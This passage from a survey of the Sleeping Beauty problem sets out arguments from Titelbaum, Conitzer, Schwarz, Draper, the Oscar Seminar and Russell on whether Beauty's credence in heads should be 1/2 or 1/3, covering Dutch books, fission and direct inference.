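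Lewis too is committed to 5/8 before Beauty learns the day. Titelbaum thinks the result is worse for double-halfers because their main motive is that facts about sleeping, waking and days of the week should not move anyone's credence in a fair coin away from 1/2. In a 2023 reply, Pust accepts the calculation but denies that it is a special problem for double-halfers. Beauty can reason from the known chance for today's coin, which gives 1/2, or from the known chance for Monday's coin, which leads to more than 1/2. Thirders and halfers must each explain why they reject one of these inferences. Ackermans answers that thirders can explain this. Beauty learns from being awake today that either Monday's coin landed tails or it is Monday, which is evidence about Monday's coin but not about today's. He says double-halfers have offered nothing comparable. His explanation will not persuade someone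 who denies that being awake is evidence about Monday's coin, but double-halfers still need an explanation of their own.

A defender of the irrelevance thesis can also reply that "Today's coin lands heads" is itself a self-locating claim, since it can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday in the same world. The thesis only concerns uncentered hypotheses, so a credence of 5/8 in this claim does not contradict the thesis. This reply does not work against Conitzer, whose hypothesis is uncentered.

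In his example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. She sees how the first coin landed on Monday and how the second landed on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees heads. What should her credence be that the two coins landed the same way?

Her credence that the two fair coins match was 1/2 on Sunday, and seeing that one landed heads seems to have no bearing on whether the other matches it. But the Halfer Rule discards only the world in which both coins landed tails, leaving heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads with a credence of 1/3 each. The coins match only in heads-heads, so her credence that they match falls to 1/3. By symmetry, it also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails. Rescaling location by location instead keeps her credence at 1/2, because heads-heads contains two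 of the four days on which she could be seeing heads.

In the bell example, under the defender's way of updating, the evidence could lower your credence in heads but never raise it. Here, everything Beauty could see lowers her credence that the coins match. She knows this on Sunday and still gives a match a credence of 1/2, which violates the Reflection Principle. A defender could reject that principle, as Elga does, but Conitzer adds a step that makes this harder. Soon after Beauty sees the coin, the researchers tell her what day it is. If she saw heads and it is Monday, only heads-heads and heads-tails remain, and the Halfer Rule returns her credence in a match to 1/2. She knew this would happen whichever day they named, and between the two credences she has not slept, taken a drug or lost any information.

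Halfers can instead reject the Halfer Rule. Conitzer suggests that a halfer could treat her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. She is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if they differ, so her credence in a match is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. But if the researchers wake her only on days whose coin landed heads, the same method gives 1/3. The method therefore makes her credence on a heads day depend on whether they would have woken her on a tails day, even though she can tell heads days from tails days. Conitzer also notes that in an example by John Pittard, this approach gives two people with the same information different credences.

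This response is harder to reconcile with the irrelevance thesis. Seeing heads rules out neither heads-heads nor heads-tails, yet the random-draw method makes the first twice as probable as the second. Applied to the original puzzle, the method yields Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads once Beauty learns that it is Monday, so someone who uses it can remain a halfer but not a double-halfer.

### Splitting in two

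Schwarz (2015) argues in *Belief update across fission* that self-locating information can affect uncentered hypotheses even when the agent has no self-locating uncertainty. Fission is the splitting of one person into two. His main example uses the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe, and each branch contains a successor of the observer.

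Suppose you give a credence of 1/2 to the Everett interpretation, on which both possible results of a measurement, M and T, occur. You divide the other 1/2 equally between a world with only M and a world with only T. If you then see M and take account only of the uncentered fact that M occurs somewhere, you discard the T-only world and your credence in the Everett interpretation rises to 2/3. Seeing T would also have raised it to 2/3. Repeated measurements would make you more and more confident in the interpretation, whatever you saw.

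Schwarz shows that someone who updates in this way will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Before the measurement, she thinks a bet is fair if it pays $3 if the Everett interpretation is false and costs $3 if it is true. Afterwards, her credence in the interpretation is 2/3, so she thinks a bet is fair if it pays $2 if the interpretation is true and costs $4 if it is false. Together, the two bets lose her $1 whether the interpretation is true or false.

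You knew where you were before the measurement, and once you see M, each remaining world has only one place where you could be. It still matters that you are the one seeing M, because this rules out the T branch of the Everett world as well as the T-only world, so your credence in the Everett interpretation stays at 1/2. The case falls outside Bradley's division between time passing and discovering where you are, and he treats fission separately, as a case where conditionalization needs modification. He agrees that the rise to 2/3 is absurd, pointing out that the same reasoning would have let people in antiquity find overwhelming evidence for the Everett interpretation by watching the weather.

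As Schwarz notes, the problem arises even without fission, whenever one hypothesis guarantees that both of two observations occur somewhere and its rivals guarantee only one each. Conitzer's coins are an example. If they differ, Beauty sees heads on one day and tails on the other, and whichever she sees, the Halfer Rule raises from 1/2 to 2/3 her credence that they differ. Schwarz's own rule, the replacement for conditionalization that he shares with Meacham, moves the credence in each location to its successor and then conditions on everything the agent has learned, including self-locating evidence. Meacham proposed it in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010), two years after defending compartmentalized conditionalization.

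## Whether relevance leads to the answer 1/3

If the irrelevance thesis is false, a halfer can't defend 1/2 just by pointing out that Beauty's waking rules out no possible world. But 1/2 could still be right, because self-locating information may be relevant when a bell rings and irrelevant when Beauty wakes up. Lewis held a view of this kind, though Titelbaum remarks that Lewis never says why "today is Monday or Tuesday" is irrelevant to the toss.

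Someone who thinks that waking counts against heads must also say how strongly. For Beauty's credence in heads to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, her evidence must be twice as probable given tails as given heads, which halves the odds on heads from 1:1 to 1:2. Draper's 2013 cases are meant to show that such evidence can count at all, and the factor of two needs a further argument.

### Titelbaum's argument for less than 1/2

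Titelbaum compares Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday night, on Monday morning when she wakes, and on Monday night after the researchers have told her what day it is.

Draper has Beauty conditionalize from Monday morning to Monday night. He allows this only when a person is still certain of everything she was certain of before, and Beauty is, because "today is Monday" keeps the same truth value all day. Her credence in heads therefore rises when she learns that it is Monday, as Elga and Lewis agree.

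Between Sunday night and Monday night, Beauty loses certainties such as "today is Sunday", so she cannot just conditionalize. Titelbaum instead uses what he calls the Proper Expansion Principle. Beauty knows the day at both times, so she can replace "today" with "Sunday" or "Monday" and express everything she believes without self-locating language. According to the principle, if such replacements are available at each time, adding the self-locating sentences to a model of her beliefs doesn't change the model's results. In the model without those sentences, she learns nothing between Sunday night and Monday night, so her credence in heads on Monday night should still be 1/2, as it was on Sunday. Her credence was lower on Monday morning than on Monday night, so it was below 1/2 when she woke.

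This argument doesn't give an exact credence in heads. Let q be Beauty's credence on waking that it is Monday, given that the coin landed tails. If her credence in heads will be 1/2 once she conditionalizes on its being Monday, her credence in heads on waking is q/(1 + q). That is 1/3 if q is 1/2, but about 0.47 if q is 0.9. Getting 1/3 this way therefore requires Elga's claim that the two tails wakings deserve equal credence.

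Titelbaum supports the principle mainly by applying it to cases that nobody disputes. In one, Olga wakes to a clock blinking 6 a.m., which she knows could be a few hours off, and goes back to sleep. When she wakes again, the clock blinks 2 p.m. The principle implies, plausibly, that she should now be as confident that it is afternoon as she was earlier that her second waking would be in the afternoon, on the supposition that the clock would then read 2 p.m.

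Halfers can still reject the argument. Lewis denies that Beauty's credence is back at 1/2 by the end of Monday, and a double-halfer denies that it rises during the day. Nick Bostrom, a double-halfer, objects that Beauty learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so. Titelbaum replies that she was certain before the announcement that nobody had told her and is certain afterwards that somebody has, so by the Proper Expansion Principle the extra sentence makes no difference. This reply will convince only those who already accept the principle.

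In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans gets a similar result by having Beauty dream before the researchers wake her. While dreaming, she has credence 1/2 in heads. When she updates on being woken today, her credence falls below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, it falls to 1/3.

### The colored papers

To get an exact number without a principle of indifference, Titelbaum changes the story. A friend on the research team rolls a fair die. If it comes up odd, he puts a red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and a blue one there on Tuesday. If it comes up even, he swaps the colors. Beauty knows the plan, and she wakes and sees the red paper.

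She still doesn't know what day it is, but she can now refer to today as "the red-paper day". She has also learned something about the world that she wasn't certain of on Sunday, namely that she wakes on the red-paper day. If the coin landed tails, this was certain to happen, because she wakes on both days. If it landed heads, it had a probability of 1/2, because she wakes only on Monday. Conditionalizing her Sunday credences gives:

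P(heads given that she wakes on the red-paper day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The factor of two now comes from an ordinary fact about the die and the coin. To argue that the answer carries over to the original puzzle, which has no papers, Titelbaum considers the moment after Beauty wakes and before she sees the paper. She knows the paper will be red or blue, and her credence in heads should be 1/3 given either color. So her credence should already be 1/3 before she looks, when she is in the same position as in the original story.

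A double-halfer can say 1/2 before Beauty sees the paper and accept 1/3 afterward, since seeing it rules out a possible world. Beauty then knows in advance that her credence will drop to 1/3 whichever color she sees, much as with Conitzer's two coins. Titelbaum objects that trivial details would have the same kind of effect. If a fly buzzes into the room, and Beauty isn't certain that one would also do so on her other waking, her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. This is awkward for a view that was attractive because it kept her credence in heads steady.

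A Lewisian halfer can keep her credence in heads at 1/2 throughout. Before looking, she gives 1/4 to heads with red and 1/4 to heads with blue, and she divides the other 1/2 equally among the four combinations of day and color that are possible after tails. Seeing red leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/8 + 1/8 for tails, so the odds are still even. To reject this calculation, Titelbaum has to say that "today is the red-paper day" adds nothing to "I wake on the red-paper day". This is the Proper Expansion Principle again, so the exact result depends on it, as the weaker one does.

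### Dutch books

Another argument for 1/3 is that Beauty will lose money if her credence is anything else. A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets at different times, each fair by the bettor's credence when she accepts it, that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock proposed one in 2004 against the answer 1/2.

Suppose that on Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails. At every waking, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 if it landed heads, which is a fair price if her credence in heads is 1/2. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and makes $10 on the second, for a net loss of $5. If it lands tails, she makes $15 on the first bet and then loses $10 at each of her two wakings, which is also a net loss of $5.

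An obvious worry is that Beauty buys the losing bet twice after tails. If a casino charged you double for every losing ticket, you would want better odds, but you wouldn't think you were less likely to win. Perhaps Beauty should likewise refuse the $10 bet while keeping her credence at 1/2. Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued that Hitchcock's argument fails. In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but think the argument faces other serious worries. They offer a new Dutch book for 1/3 that they say avoids them.

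Conitzer describes their bets against Lewis's credences. There are only two, one on Sunday and one on Monday after the researchers have told Beauty the day. For example:

- On Sunday, her credence in tails is 1/2, so she pays $15 for $30 if tails.
- On Monday, her credence in heads is 2/3, so she pays $20 for $30 if heads.

She has paid $35 and will get back $30 however the coin lands. Nobody sells her the same bet twice, and she knows what day it is each time, so the bookie isn't exploiting her ignorance of the date.

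The double-halfer breaks even on these bets, because her credence in heads is still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, so she will pay only $15 for the second bet. A thirder also gives heads 1/2 at that point and breaks even too. The two bets count against Lewis's 2/3, but they don't by themselves establish 1/3 on waking.

A bookie might try to exploit the thirder in the same way, since her credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose she pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 if heads, and $20 on waking for one that returns $30 if tails. If the bookie offers the second bet only on Monday, she loses $5 however the coin lands. But then he is using knowledge of the day that she lacks, and Conitzer points out that she might infer from the offer that it is Monday. If he offers the bet at every waking, she still loses $5 after heads, but after tails she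 buys the winning bet twice and gains $5 overall.

### The argument from objective probability

In *An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism*, the Oscar Seminar (2008) starts from probabilities in the world, whereas most of the arguments so far have been about how a person's credences should change. The Seminar, a group of philosophers around John Pollock at the University of Arizona, distinguishes indefinite probabilities, which concern things of a kind, from definite ones, which concern a particular case. The probability that a human baby is female is indefinite, and it doesn't change when you examine one baby and find that she is a girl.

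Direct inference is the step from an indefinite probability to a definite one. For example, an insurer estimates a particular driver's chance of having an accident from the accident rate among drivers like her. The usual rule, Reichenbach's principle, is to use the most specific description that you know fits the case and for which you know the probability.

On Sunday, Beauty knows only that hers is a fair coin toss in a Sleeping Beauty experiment, so she infers 1/2. After she wakes, she has the more specific information that she woke a short while ago, say between 10 and 11 minutes ago, and remembers no earlier waking in the experiment. How often is that true of a time during such an experiment?

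Suppose the experiment lasts 72 hours and Beauty thinks she woke within a particular interval of d hours. If the coin lands heads, there is one waking, so a time chosen uniformly at random from the 72 hours has a probability of d/72 of fitting her description. If it lands tails, there are two wakings and the probability is 2d/72. Her evidence is twice as probable given tails, and the coin is fair, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The length of the experiment cancels out. For a biased coin with probability a of heads, the same reasoning gives a/(2 − a), so if a is 2/3, Beauty's answer should be 1/2.

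This gets the factor of two from an explicit assumption that the present is a time drawn uniformly at random from the whole experiment. A halfer can ask why the draw should include times when Beauty is asleep. If it includes only her wakings, as in Conitzer's random-draw method, she is certain to find herself awake whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the factor disappears.

Pust raised a different objection in 2011. Beauty also knows that her toss belongs to a Sleeping Beauty experiment, and half of all such tosses land heads. This description concerns two things, a toss and an experiment, whereas the Seminar's concerns three, a toss, an experiment and a time. Pust argued that Reichenbach's principle ranks only descriptions of the same things, so the Seminar cannot use it to set aside the description of the pair as less specific. If he is right, the inferences to 1/2 and 1/3 defeat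 each other, and Beauty can conclude nothing by direct inference.

Thorn (2011), a member of the Seminar, replies in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity* with a cinema that shows two films in a day, a comedy and a documentary. Ninety people go to the comedy and ten to the documentary. Pat went to one of them, and you know nothing else about Pat. The probability that Pat saw the documentary is surely 1/10, because only a tenth of the audience saw it, even though half of the films shown were documentaries. The inference to 1/10 relies on a description of a person and a film, while the inference to 1/2 relies on a description of a film alone. On Pust's criterion, neither would defeat the other. Thorn concludes that we should prefer the description that contains more of what you know, however many things it mentions. The example is convincing against Pust's criterion,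 but it doesn't show that a time drawn evenly from the experiment is the right model for Beauty's "now".

Draper (2017), in *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn't so simple*, also argues that the Seminar's reasoning is unsound, but develops a new objection rather than defending Pust's. It is based on another reason for Beauty to infer 1/2, and Draper thinks it survives Thorn's reply.

Draper rejected this argument for 1/3, but not 1/3 itself. She later acknowledged that Beauty can override the reason for 1/2 with a more specific description that includes the fact that the researchers wake her today. Draper now defends her own direct inference to 1/3, which relies on expected values of indefinite probabilities (roughly, averages over the values they might have). She has also said that she is happy to give up conditionalization as a rule for uncentered hypotheses, which fits her 2013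 position.

Horgan (2019), who was a member of the Seminar, defends its original argument against two objections in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*. He answers one by defining when a description of several things is logically stronger than a description of fewer, so that the Seminar's inference conforms to Reichenbach's principle. He answers the other, presumably Draper's, by refining the principle itself, a change he considers well motivated apart from Sleeping Beauty.

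### What Beauty's evidence includes

In *Sleeping Beauty’s Evidence*, a handbook chapter published in 2023, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2020) asks what Beauty's evidence supports at the time she has it, setting aside how she should update. Russell imagines that you wake up with no idea where you are or what day it is. You learn from trustworthy index cards that it is Monday or Tuesday and that someone has flipped a fair coin. You now have four possibilities, each with probability 1/4. You then learn from a last card that you don't wake on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. This eliminates the combination of heads and Tuesday and leaves each of the other three possibilities with probability 1/3.

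Beauty has all of this evidence when she wakes, even though she learned the rules on Sunday instead of from a card. Russell combines evidence that she has at the same time, so he doesn't need her to have had a prior credence on Sunday in "I woke up today". He thinks the four equal probabilities follow from the conventions for reading puzzles, just as we assume that a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, so he doesn't rely on a general principle of indifference.

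He adds a bystander who is awake on both days and doesn't know which day it is. Seeing Beauty wake clearly gives the bystander evidence against heads, since Beauty might have been asleep if the coin had landed heads. Beauty observes the same fact, but unlike the bystander, she could never have observed herself asleep, and halfers such as Bradley think this makes her waking uninformative. Russell disagrees. Suppose you ask a friend to wake you tonight if you are popular and to let you sleep otherwise. If you find yourself awake, you have evidence that you are popular, even though you could not have found yourself asleep.

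This much of Beauty's evidence supports 1/3, but she may have more. On some accounts, a person's evidence includes what she actually remembers, not just how things seem to her. On Monday, nobody has yet tampered with Beauty's memory, so perhaps she remembers that yesterday was Sunday. If she does, her evidence entails that it is Monday, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. On Tuesday, she only seems to remember this, so her evidence still supports 1/3. The right credence then depends on the day, even though the two wakings feel exactly alike.

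On Monday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 because waking counts against heads and the evidence that it is Monday exactly cancels that effect. This differs from the usual halfer's reasoning. Beauty also does not divide her credence in tails between the two days, as Lewis thinks she should, because on Monday her evidence rules out Tuesday.

Many people will reply that Beauty can't trust her memory when she knows that the researchers may have erased a day. Russell finds this reply natural but not obviously right. Lewis stipulated that her total evidence is the same at both wakings, so in his version she can't tell that it is Monday. The case for 1/3 then stands unless a halfer can find other evidence that shifts it. Russell is also sympathetic to the idea that what counts as a person's evidence depends on why we are asking. If so, there may be no single credence in heads that Beauty ought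 to have.
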